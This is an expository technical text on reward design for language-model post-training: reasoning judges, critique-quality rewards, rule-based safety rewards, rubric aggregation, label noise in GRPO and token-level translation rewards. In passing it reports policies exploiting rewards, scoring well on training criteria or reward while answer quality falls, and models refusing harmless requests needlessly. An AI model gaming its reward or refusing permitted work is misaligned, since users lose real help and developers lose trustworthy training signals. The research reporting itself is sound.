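*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes a closer comparison between two kinds of judge built from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. One kind reasons before it scores and the other doesn't. A much larger model graded the policies trained with each kind, and those trained with reasoning judges reached higher peak grades. Both groups' grades later fell while their training rewards stayed high, but they fell less with reasoning judges.

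Gains in the judge's accuracy lead to smaller gains in the policy. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from about 70% to 81%, but the policy gained only 1.5 points. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that the rollouts for a prompt can still be all correct or all incorrect.

A judge's usefulness in training also depends on whose answers it has learned to assess. Whitehouse and colleagues trained two more judges from the same model, one on answers from a Llama model and one on answers from the larger Qwen3-8B. Both became more accurate on answers like those in their training data, but the policies trained with them reached only 41.1% and 40.4%, less than the policy trained with the untrained judge. A judge's benchmark accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will assess a particular policy's rollouts.

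### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

A judge's verdict can be right even when its critique is wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly prefers the first, but in its critique it calls both factually correct and praises the first for its structure. The human reviewer preferred the first because the second contains historical errors.

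A judge model can reach the correct verdict but write a flawed critique. One study measured how often this happens using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences in writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, compared the main arguments in each judge's critique, including its own, with those in the human explanation. Among correct verdicts from three 2025 models, the share with a flawed critique was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a seven-billion-parameter judge. *R-Align* (2026) calls the same problem "spurious correctness".

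The problem was very rare when the same kind of test used mathematics problems, because competition problems are hard to answer correctly by luck. A judge that compares two answers, however, has a 50% chance of guessing right. Suppose it finds the decisive flaw in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of those correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. If training rewards only the verdict, it reinforces the critiques that accompany lucky guesses as much as the sound ones.

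These percentages probably include some sound critiques, because the comparison would count a judge's valid point as flawed if the human reviewer had left it out. Wang and colleagues checked their method of comparing main arguments on only 49 examples, where it agreed with their own labels in up to 92% of cases. When they asked a language model directly whether a critique was sound, agreement was much lower, at 73% for the best of three models and 27% for the weakest.

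A critique can also be accurate without having influenced the score. A judge could write that summary C has the wrong date and still give it a 9. Overlap with human critiques measures whether the reasons are good, so it can't show whether the judge based the score on them.

### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to pay the judge extra for critiques that resemble human ones. During training, the judge's reward is

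$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + w\,c & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

Here c is 1 if the overlap between the critique's main arguments and the human critique's has an F1 score above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The F1 score accounts for both missing and superfluous arguments. The weight w is between 0 and 1.

The bonus makes the biggest difference when all the verdicts in a GRPO group are right. Suppose the judge makes four correct judgments of the same pair, two with sound critiques and two with flawed ones. With a reward for the verdict alone, all four get 1 and the judge learns nothing. With w = 0.5, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1. The average is 1.25, so the judgments with sound critiques get a positive advantage and those with flawed critiques get a negative one. In a group with many wrong verdicts,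 however, a correct verdict with a flawed critique can still get an above-average reward.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for the verdict by a reward for the critique, so a correct verdict with worthless reasons gets no reward. The critique reward is also higher when the judge lists the most important reasons first.

Human critiques are expensive and most preference datasets have none, so Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the judge's critique. They kept updating it as the judge's writing changed, because a version trained only at the start became steadily less accurate. Using the bonus only for examples with human critiques worked worse than using no bonus.

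Across seven benchmarks, the bonus raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter judge from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports the higher average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its individual results. Three public 8-billion-parameter scalar models scored between 65.7% and 68.7% on the same benchmarks. A 32-billion-parameter critique-writing judge reached 73.0%, slightly ahead of a 70-billion-parameter scalar model at 71.8%. The training data differed, but the pattern suggests that writing a critique first improves accuracy mainly in larger judges.

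The policy results were clearer. Wang and colleagues trained one policy with the seven-billion-parameter judge and another with a judge trained only on verdicts. The first policy won 52% of direct comparisons and lost 39%, and the rest were ties. Its answers were also shorter, so the graders weren't simply rewarding length.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, object that this method reduces a human critique to a single number, much as ordinary training does with critiques of answers. Their method trains two helper models. One learns from human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. The other marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's score is

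$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that matches three of four points and omits the fourth gets a score, q, of 0.86. If it includes the fourth but gets it wrong, q is 0.75. When the judge's verdict is correct, its reward is 1 plus q times a weight. The formula is fixed, but it scores the judge's critiques, not the policy's answers.

The list of points also helps when the judge gets every verdict in a group wrong. The judge sees which points one of its critiques missed or misstated and tries again, without being told which answer is better. If the new verdict is right, it replaces the old one, so the group contains a correct verdict to learn from. The judge trains on the new critique as if it had written it without help, and the judge doesn't need either helper model after training.

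Li and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of them with human critiques, and trained every method on the same two base models. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks, which differ slightly from those above.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

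In this rerun, Wang and colleagues' bonus made almost no difference to accuracy, while Li and colleagues' own method raised it by about three points. With the larger base model, 17% of the method's correct verdicts had flawed critiques, compared with 26% when the reward left out the critique score. The measure of flawed critiques again uses overlap with human critiques, which is close to what the method trains for.

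Training with the EnGRICH judge also produced a better policy than training with the verdict-only judge. A four-billion-parameter model started at 84.8% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Its score fell to 83.7% after training with the verdict-only judge and rose to 87.1% after training with the EnGRICH judge.

### The cost of a written critique

A scalar reward model processes each answer once, while a judge that writes a critique first generates it token by token, often using hundreds of tokens for a single score. Sampling several critiques per answer multiplies this computation. With eight rollouts per prompt and eight critiques of each rollout, the judge writes 64 critiques for one prompt.

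Written scores are also coarse, so two responses can tie. DeepSeek-GRM has ten possible scores, and Whitehouse and colleagues' mathematics judge has two. Liu and colleagues break ties at random when they measure accuracy, but during training, GRPO gives tied rollouts the same advantage. Critic-RM avoids most ties because its output layer produces a continuous score. Another option is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each. This raised the accuracy of one of Liu and colleagues' comparison judges from 67.6% to 68.1% with eight samples.

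Comparing answers in pairs gives finer scores but requires more judgments. For open-ended prompts, Whitehouse and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter judge compare every rollout with every other one in both orders, then averaged each rollout's scores. Eight rollouts require 56 judgments this way, rather than eight when each is scored separately. On a benchmark of hard prompts, the policy trained on these averages won 8.5% of its comparisons, compared with 6.4% for the starting policy and 5.3% for a policy trained on separate scores.

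Once a program has read the score, it usually discards the critique. Whitehouse and colleagues use only the scores to update the policy, so a critique hundreds of tokens long can be reduced to a single 0 or 1. Critiques can also help a model revise answers. Wang and colleagues gave critiques to a stronger model and told it to revise answers based only on what the critiques said. On HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, 87.2% of the revised answers were correct when the critiques came from their judge, compared with 82.3% when they came from the judge trained on verdicts alone.

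## How does a fixed function turn critique labels into a reward?

A developer can use a fixed function to compute the reward from a critic's or grader's labels, instead of letting a generative reward model choose the score. The critic or grader produces these labels by answering narrow questions about a rollout, such as whether the date is right and how serious an error is. The scoring function is often just a few lines of code. It always gives the same number for the same labels, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

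### Deducting points for each error

The pass/fail reward for the incident summaries was already a scoring function, but a crude one that ignored minor errors. A finer one deducts one point for each minor error and five for each major error:

$$r = -\,(n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}})$$

| Summary | Labels | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | +3.25 |
| B | One minor | −1 | +2.25 |
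| C | One major | −5 | −1.75 |
| D | One major, two minor | −7 | −3.75 |

The average reward is −3.25, and the rewards again rank the summaries in order from A to D. B has a positive advantage despite its error because GRPO compares it only with the other three summaries, two of which are much worse. Every token in a summary still shares one advantage. Penalizing only the words "17 March" would require a different kind of conversion.

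With these weights, a summary with the right date and six minor errors would score −6, below C's −5. A developer who finds that unacceptable might raise the penalty for a major error to 100. The rewards become 0, −1, −100 and −102. The original version of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, then gives A an advantage of 1.01 and B 0.99, compared with 1.14 and 0.79 under the milder penalty. With the heavier penalty, training barely favors six hours over seven in any group that contains a wrong date.

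### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

An early full example of this approach comes from safety training, where a chat model learns which requests to refuse and how. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report that some of their human annotators, ranking answers to users who talked about self-harm, favored those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries. Correcting such a habit usually means relabeling old comparisons or collecting new ones. Mu and colleagues instead write the instructions into the reward itself.

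Their written policy assigns each request one of three ideal responses. A hard refusal contains a brief apology and says that the model can't help. A soft refusal, meant for users who talk about harming themselves, also acknowledges how the user feels. For harmless requests, the model should simply comply. The reward then takes shape in four steps:

1. The developers break the policy into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. Examples are "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language that criticizes the user's request".
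2. A grader reads the prompt, the answer and the instructions for one proposition, and may output only "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" becomes a *feature*, a number such as 0.92.
3. Ranking rules state which combinations are better. When the model should refuse, a plain refusal is ideal, a judgmental refusal is worse, and an answer with the forbidden content is worst. The full system has five such classes. Multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescaling, gives the probability of each class, which serves as a further feature.
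4. A linear formula adds the weighted features to the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness.

For prompt p and answer c, with features φ_1 to φ_N, the formula is

$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

There are 18 to 23 features, depending on which response is ideal. The questions are deliberately narrow because Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate at deciding whether a text contains an apology than at rating an answer against a long policy.

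The weights come from synthetic comparisons. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four answers to order. If the right response was a refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the forbidden content. The developers knew the correct ranking in advance because they had asked for each defect. They then chose the weights that minimize a *hinge loss* over pairs of answers:

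$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model scores instructions for building a bomb at 2.0 and a polite refusal at 0.5. To bring the loss to zero, the rule-based part then has to favor the refusal by at least 2.5 points. Because there are so few weights to set, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough.

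People write the policy and label a small set of answers to check the grader. The researchers labeled 518 answers by hand and reworded the grader's instructions to bring its verdicts closer to theirs. The smallest of four grader models was right 43.8% of the time, the next two sizes 68.1% and 74.8%, and the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, 93.6%. That last figure may be slightly high because the researchers tuned the instructions on the same answers. Models trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe.

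In the main comparison, researchers from the team judged answers from three large policies without knowing which policy had written each answer. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is low if either percentage is low.

| Reward used in training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
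| Reward model with human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness plus rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based reward beat human feedback here because it caused fewer needless refusals, although human feedback did better on safety alone. The rule-based reward led the helpfulness-only policy by 1.3 points, with a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8 on each score, so this test is weak evidence that the rules helped. Results on 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations are clearer evidence. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, classified 85.7% of the helpfulness-only policy's answers as safe, compared with 95.2% with the rule-based reward and 98.8% with human feedback.

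The human-feedback policy in the table was a second attempt. The first one refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its comparison data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues had to add refusals to the comparisons by hand and retrain the reward model. A rule-based reward avoids this failure because it penalizes any needless refusal the policy writes, even if the comparison data contains no example of one.

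They also tried setting the weights by hand, in steps from 1 for the ideal class down to −1 for forbidden content. On a smaller policy, the F1 score fell only from 94.1 to 93.1. But when the policy should have refused, 2.9% of its answers had the ideal style, compared with 76.7% with fitted weights. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised this to 67.5%. The multiplication doesn't change how the rules rank any two answers, but it increases the rule-based points relative to the helpfulness score, which they were too small to outweigh at the original scale.

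### Should code or a judge combine the verdicts?

Safety rules apply to whole classes of requests, but each question about medicine or physics needs its own criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually using a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. An essential criterion in its rubric is that the answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and an optional one is that it explains what the patient's base deficit means.

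Their *explicit aggregation* leaves the sum to code. A grader checks each criterion separately, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Pitfalls get 0.9, and their wording is positive, as in "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the points by staying clear of the mistake. If a rubric has two essential criteria, two important ones and one optional one, an answer that meets both essential criteria and one important one gets 2.7/3.7 = 0.73. The division keeps rewards between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is.

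With *implicit aggregation*, a judge reads the answer and the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The rubric guides the judge, but no formula calculates the rating from the criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with each method, and implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall. They conclude that fixed sums are easier to interpret but "can be brittle". The rubrics helped. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, a policy trained with implicit aggregation scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one whose judge rated answers without a rubric.

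The importance labels seem to have contributed little. In a separate test, a policy trained with complete rubrics scored 37.2%, and one trained without the labels scored 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so including more criteria made a bigger difference than weighting them. A language model wrote these rubrics, and its importance labels may not have been accurate enough to help.

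*Rubrics as Rewards* leaves open whether the problem is the sum itself or only its hand-picked weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates the effect of the sum by keeping every criterion's text fixed and changing only how the verdicts become a reward. It trains a four-billion-parameter model on medical prompts and reports two scores. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is easy to find in the answer.

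| How the criteria become a reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate verdicts | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One judge score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The policy trained on the weighted sum did worst of the three on both measures, and the one trained on the judge's single score did best. All three ended far below the untrained model on appropriateness, partly because they learned to collect points that were easy to earn. Ordinary fine-tuning on ready-made answers to the same kind of prompt raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the prompts did not cause the drop.

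This is evidence against summing separate verdicts, but it doesn't show that a better formula would fail. In both of the better arrangements, the grader read all the criteria in a group at once and returned one verdict for the group, so a model rather than code weighed those criteria together. The experiment didn't include separate verdicts with a gate in code. The advantage also shrank in science, where neither arrangement recovered more than 3.2 points of the lost appropriateness, while rewriting the criteria into a few broader requirements recovered 7.5 points.

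### Gates, caps and separate normalization

A sum allows compensation, meaning that an answer can make up for a serious failure with several small successes. A *gate* rules this out by giving credit only if every criterion in a group holds. If q_i is 1 when an answer meets criterion i, and W_k is the total weight of group k, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

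Under a sum, raising the chance of meeting a criterion increases the expected reward in proportion to that criterion's own weight. Under a gate, the increase is proportional to the weight of the whole group multiplied by the chance that the other criteria hold, assuming the criteria are independent. The policy therefore gains most from improving on the criterion in the group that it meets least often. For example, suppose a group requires the correct date and the correct duration, and the policy gets them right 20% and 90% of the time. A small improvement on the date then raises the expected reward 4.5 times as much as the same improvement on the duration.

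Gates also create ties. If one gate covers everything, only the flawless summary A gets a reward of 1, and training pushes B down as hard as D. In a group with no flawless rollout, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this extreme by merging all the criteria for a prompt into one unit. In about two-thirds of the rollout groups, every rollout then received the same reward. Appropriateness was 36.9, about the same as with several rewritten groups of criteria, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. When each group of criteria had four levels of credit instead of all or nothing, appropriateness was 36.3, so strict gates have no proven advantage over softer ones.

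The method also adds a *failure clause* to each group, a condition such as "delays urgent care" that cancels the group's credit no matter what else the answer contains. Points earned elsewhere in the group can offset only ordinary deductions. Removing the clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

A *cap* limits how far the reward can go in one direction. If the developer sets a floor of −5 for the incident summaries, the rewards become 0, −1, −5 and −5, and C ties with D. The floor helps when a rollout goes badly wrong. If D were gibberish and lost 40 points, the average without a floor would be −11.5, and C would get an advantage of +6.5. Training would make C's wrong date more likely, only because another summary was terrible. With the floor, C's advantage is −2.25. The tie between C and D does little harm, as with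 the pass/fail reward. However, if every rollout in a group contained a major error, they would all hit the floor and the policy would learn nothing from that group.

*Separate normalization* rescales each part of a reward by its own average and standard deviation within the group before adding the parts. Developers may want this when one part has a much wider range than another, but it interferes with severity weights. The four summaries contain 0, 0, 1 and 1 major errors (standard deviation 0.5) and 0, 1, 0 and 2 minor errors (standard deviation 0.83). After rescaling, a major error lowers the reward by 2 points and a minor one by 1.2, so the ratio drops from 5 to about 1.7. Multiplying the counts by any weights beforehand makes no difference because the rescaling cancels them. Applying the weights afterward does have an effect, but the penalty for an error still depends on which errors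 the other rollouts contain.

The table shows the advantages under each function. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

| Scoring function | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, minor = 1 and major = 5 | +3.25 | +2.25 | −1.75 | −3.75 |
| Same sum with a floor of −5 | +2.75 | +1.75 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| Single gate, 1 only if flawless | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
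| Major and minor errors normalized separately | +1.90 | +0.70 | −0.10 | −2.51 |

With separate normalization, C is almost an average summary, and training would barely discourage its wrong date.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

The arithmetic so far treats each label as yes or no. Many systems, including Rule-Based Rewards, instead use the grader's confidence because it produces fewer ties. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that confidence scores introduce unintended weights.

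Their grader's score for a criterion is log P(yes) − log P(no), which is positive when the grader leans toward yes. The *reward gain* of criterion k is the gap between the average score of answers that truly meet it and the average score of answers that don't:

$$\Delta_k = \bar{D}_k^{\,\text{met}} - \bar{D}_k^{\,\text{unmet}}$$

Suppose a grader is very confident about dates, typically scoring a correct one +12 and a wrong one −12, but less confident about tone, which it scores +2 or −2. The gain, or difference between the two scores, is 24 for dates and 4 for tone, so in an equally weighted sum, a correct date counts six times as much as a suitable tone. If the developer assigns weights, a criterion's actual influence is its weight times its gain. On PointRubric, a dataset with a true label for every criterion, the gains from a seven-billion-parameter grader averaged 22, with a standard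 deviation of about 9.

Fan and colleagues tried to correct for unequal gains by rescaling each criterion until all the gains were equal. They used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have, and the rankings mostly got worse. The share of answer groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on PointRubric and from 14.9% to 12.4% on RubricHub-6, a harder set with 16 criteria per prompt. Across three kinds of score and two datasets, rescaling helped in one case out of six.

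Rescaling fails because it also magnifies noise. Suppose the grader's scores vary by about 3 points around their typical values. Dividing the date scores by 24 reduces this variation to about 0.13, but dividing the tone scores by 4 reduces it only to 0.75. A tone score that is high by chance can then cancel out most of the credit for a correct date.

Fan and colleagues split the reward difference between two answers into three parts. If answer i meets S_i criteria, answer j meets S_j, and there are K criteria with an average gain of Δ̄, then

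$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K} + \text{imbalance} + \text{noise}$$

The opening term always favors the answer that meets more criteria, as long as the grader is right on average. The imbalance term favors the answer that meets the high-gain criteria, which can be either one. The raw scores ranked 99.0% of PointRubric pairs correctly when the imbalance term favored the better answer, and 86.4% when it favored the worse one.

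The solution is to limit each criterion's score instead of the total. For every group of rollouts, a program sorts all the scores, splits them into a low cluster and a high cluster, and finds the median of each. It then raises any score below the low median to that median and lowers any score above the high median to that one. This preserves moderate differences but prevents an extreme score from deciding the ranking alone. The table gives the results with a 27-billion-parameter grader. The last column shows how a seven-billion-parameter policy performed on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, after GRPO training with each kind of score. The policy scored 43.3 before training.

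| Score per criterion | Perfect order, PointRubric | Perfect order, RubricHub-6 | Trained policy, WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 84.9% | 37.0% | 45.8 |
| Yes or no | 62.8% | 17.2% | – |
| Probability of yes | 85.1% | 36.1% | 48.5 |
| Clipped at two medians | 85.4% | 42.1% | 52.2 |

The yes-or-no scores do badly mainly because they often tie, and any tie between answers of different quality counts as a mistake. Clipping hardly improves the PointRubric rankings, but the policy trained on clipped scores did 6.4 points better than the one trained on raw scores. This gap is far larger than the variation across three training runs.

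The ranking test counts an answer as better if it meets more criteria, with each criterion counting equally. On this test, the importance weights supplied with PointRubric helped in four of ten settings and hurt in four. These results are weak evidence about whether such weights are right, because the test ignores importance. For example, it would rank a summary with a wrong date and perfect style above one with the right date and two clumsy sentences.

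### What a false label does

Suppose the critic confuses the day of the leak with the day of the report, and marks "14 March" in the flawless summary A as a major error. The rewards are now −5, −1, −5 and −7, and their average is −4.5.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage with correct labels | +3.25 | +2.25 | −1.75 | −3.75 |
| Advantage with a false major error on A | −0.50 | +3.50 | −0.50 | −2.50 |
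| Advantage with C's major error missed | +2.00 | +1.00 | +2.00 | −5.00 |

Training now pushes the best summary down as hard as it does C, whose date really is wrong. The only summary that becomes more likely is B, which has the wrong duration. One false label changed all four advantages because it lowered the group's average. In general, a false deduction of w points in a group of G rollouts lowers the affected rollout's advantage by w(1 − 1/G) and raises each of the others by w/G. With four rollouts and a five-point penalty, these shifts are 3.75 and 1.25. With 64 rollouts they are 4.92 and 0.08, so a larger group reduces the effect on the other rollouts but not on the one with the false label.

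A missed error also harms training. If the critic overlooks the wrong date in C, C gets the same advantage as A, and the update reinforces both dates equally.

The severity weight determines how much a false label lowers the reward. A false *minor* error on A would only tie it with B, at +2.5 each. A developer who can't rely on the critic to check dates therefore has a reason to deduct fewer than five points for a wrong date, however serious the error is. The developer could also scale the deduction by the grader's confidence. If the grader gave a 60% probability that A's date was wrong, A would lose three points instead of five, and its advantage would be +1, which is positive but still below B's +3.

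Random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones. If the critic added false errors to all summaries at the same rate, regardless of content, the average reward would drop equally for all of them and GRPO's baseline would remove the drop. The updates would be noisier but would still point in the right direction over many groups. Suppose instead that the critic consistently confuses two dates, always marking the correct one, 14 March, as a major error and always accepting 17 March. The rewards for A, B, C and D are then −5, −6, 0 and −2. C has the highest advantage, +3.25, so training steadily pushes the policy to write the wrong date, even though the code adds up the points correctly.

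### What a fixed function makes easier

Keeping the arithmetic in code lets people trace and change it. If C receives −5, the stored record shows one major error at "17 March", which a reviewer can check against the incident report. A judge that rates C four out of ten may also give an explanation, but no rule derives the score from that explanation. With a fixed function, the reviewer can tell whether a strange reward comes from a bad label or a bad weight, which need different fixes.

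Changing a weight requires no new labels. If the developer decides that a minor error should subtract two points, the program can recompute every stored reward within seconds. The four summaries then get rewards of 0, −2, −5 and −9, with advantages of +4, +2, −1 and −5. The developer can check old rollouts for pairs that change order before starting another training run. A policy that has already finished training doesn't change unless it is trained again on the new rewards.

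Changing the meaning of a label takes more work. If the plant decides that a wrong duration is a major error after all, the critic has to read the summaries again. That is still quicker than going back to human labelers. Mu and colleagues point out that a correction to the grader's instructions applies to all the data at once, while changing the labelers' instructions may mean throwing out old labels and collecting new ones. Each round with human data is also slow because developers often discover a problem only after the policy has finished training.

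Only the scoring function is deterministic. The grader is a language model, and if its output is randomly sampled, it can label the same answer differently on different runs. Replacing it with a newer version can shift every reward even though the code stays the same. The weights can also be wrong. Rule-Based Rewards fits them to a ranking that people wrote beforehand, so the fitting can't reveal a mistake in that ranking.

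Some qualities are also hard to break into labels. Mu and colleagues doubt that explicit rules could easily capture what makes an essay good. They suggest using rules for requirements that a grader can check, such as avoiding slang, and leaving coherence to a reward model trained on human preferences. Their own formula already combines a rule-based term with a reward model term. When they added the rule-based term to a reward model that encouraged needless refusals, those refusals fell by about 16 percentage points.

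## How do located errors become rewards for single words and steps?

With GRPO, the scoring functions described so far give every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose summary C has 30 tokens, and the wrong date takes up three of them ("1", "7" and "March"). When a major error deducted five points and a minor one deducted one, C's advantage was −1.75. That value applies to all 30 tokens, so 90% of the negative signal falls on correct text. A penalty on the span the critic marked, "17 March", would affect only those three tokens.

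*Credit assignment* means working out how much each part of an answer contributed to the result. GRPO does some of this by comparing rollouts. The table shows the sum of the advantages of all the summaries that contain a given phrase.

| Phrase | Appears in | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| "14 March" | A, B | +5.5 |
| "17 March" | C, D | −5.5 |
| "six hours" | A, C | +1.5 |
| "seven hours" | B, D | −1.5 |
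| "cleaning team" | D | −3.75 |
| "Nobody was hurt" | A, B, C, D | 0 |

The wrong date gets the largest penalty, and "Nobody was hurt", which appears in all four summaries, gets zero. But "cleaning team" gets more than twice the penalty of "seven hours", although the critic rated both errors minor. This is because "cleaning team" appears only in D, so it gets the full penalty for D's wrong date. The zero is only approximate, because different words come before "Nobody was hurt" in each summary, so the gradients differ. With a few rollouts of a long answer, most phrases appear only once, which leaves little to compare.

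In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues argued for more detailed feedback, an approach known as Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Translation researchers had already trained systems on words that people marked as right or wrong. Later work used models instead of people to mark errors, and graded the errors by severity.

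### Error spans in machine translation

Translation had a standard way to label errors long before language models wrote critiques. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators highlight each error, assign it a category such as fluency or accuracy, and rate it minor, major or critical. The result is similar to the critic's record for summary C, but it doesn't include an explanation or a repair.

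In *xCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the locations and severities of errors. Its input is a translation with the source text, a reference translation, or both. One output layer scores the whole sentence. Another labels each token of the translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. A program then joins neighboring error tokens into an *error span*, which takes the severity of its worst token. Only 1% of the errors in the main set of human labels were critical, so the researchers added artificial ones, such as translations replaced with an unrelated sentence.

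xCOMET also computes a whole-sentence score from the spans, much like the scoring functions in the previous section. A minor error costs 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 10, and the score is 1 minus the total divided by 25, with a floor of zero. A translation with one major error gets 0.8.

In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2026) assign rewards to individual tokens instead of computing a total. A *severity map* gives each severity level a number, and every token in a span receives the number for that span's severity. They compared five maps by training the same English-to-French model with each. The last column shows the results on COMET-22, a learned translation metric that did not supply the rewards.

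| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM-style penalties | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| MQM-style, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Custom | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Custom, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 86.01, so only one of the five maps improved the score. That map gives even critical errors a positive reward. This can work because Ramos and colleagues trained with PPO, which subtracts a value model's prediction from the reward. If the value model predicts about 8 for the next token, a token that earns 2 counts as roughly −6. They attribute the map's success to its gradual steps between levels, but the reversed custom map has equally gradual steps and didn't help, so gradual steps can't be the whole explanation.

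A map with only positive rewards also favors longer outputs. Summary C would earn 27 × 8 + 3 × 2 = 222 points, 18 fewer than if its date were right, but three extra correct tokens would add 24 points and more than make up for the error. This kind of padding is limited in translation, where the source text largely determines how long the output should be, but not in summarization.

The main experiments compared rewards per token with rewards per sentence for three models translating from English to German. Both kinds of reward came from the same error spans, since the sentence reward was a weighted average of the token severities. The scores are again from COMET-22.

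| Model | Fine-tuning only | One reward per sentence | One reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, 1.3B | 65.20 | 65.40 | 66.43 |
| Tower, 7B | 72.18 | 72.41 | 74.66 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 69.86 | 70.39 | 71.12 |

Token rewards did better in all three cases. They still did better, by a smaller margin, when the sentence reward was xCOMET's own overall score. However, COMET-22 and xCOMET come from the same family of metrics and may miss the same errors. On English to French, token rewards did worse on chrF, a simpler metric that counts the character sequences a translation shares with a reference. They scored 60.1, compared with 67.6 for sentence rewards.

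Human judgments were mixed. Two professional translators rated 200 older, mostly short test sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave the token-trained model 66.9 and the sentence-trained model 66.8, and the other gave them 56.1 and 57.6. On a newer test set with longer texts, the token-trained version of Tower averaged 82.6, 2.3 points higher than the sentence-trained version, and it gained most on the longest texts. This fits the credit assignment argument, because a single score for a long text covers more correct words.

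Ramos and colleagues also report that training was more stable with token rewards, since the average reward rose more steadily. They note that the two reward scales aren't directly comparable, so the reward curves are weaker evidence than the translation scores.

### From a written critique to token rewards

xCOMET labels tokens without giving reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, start from a written critique. For each training example, GPT-4o reasons about an answer, writes a critique, and quotes the "good spans" and "poor spans" that the critique supports. An eight-billion-parameter model learns to write the critique and the quotes itself. During policy training, a program gives each token a reward of +1 if it lies in a good span, −1 if it lies in a poor span, and 0 otherwise.

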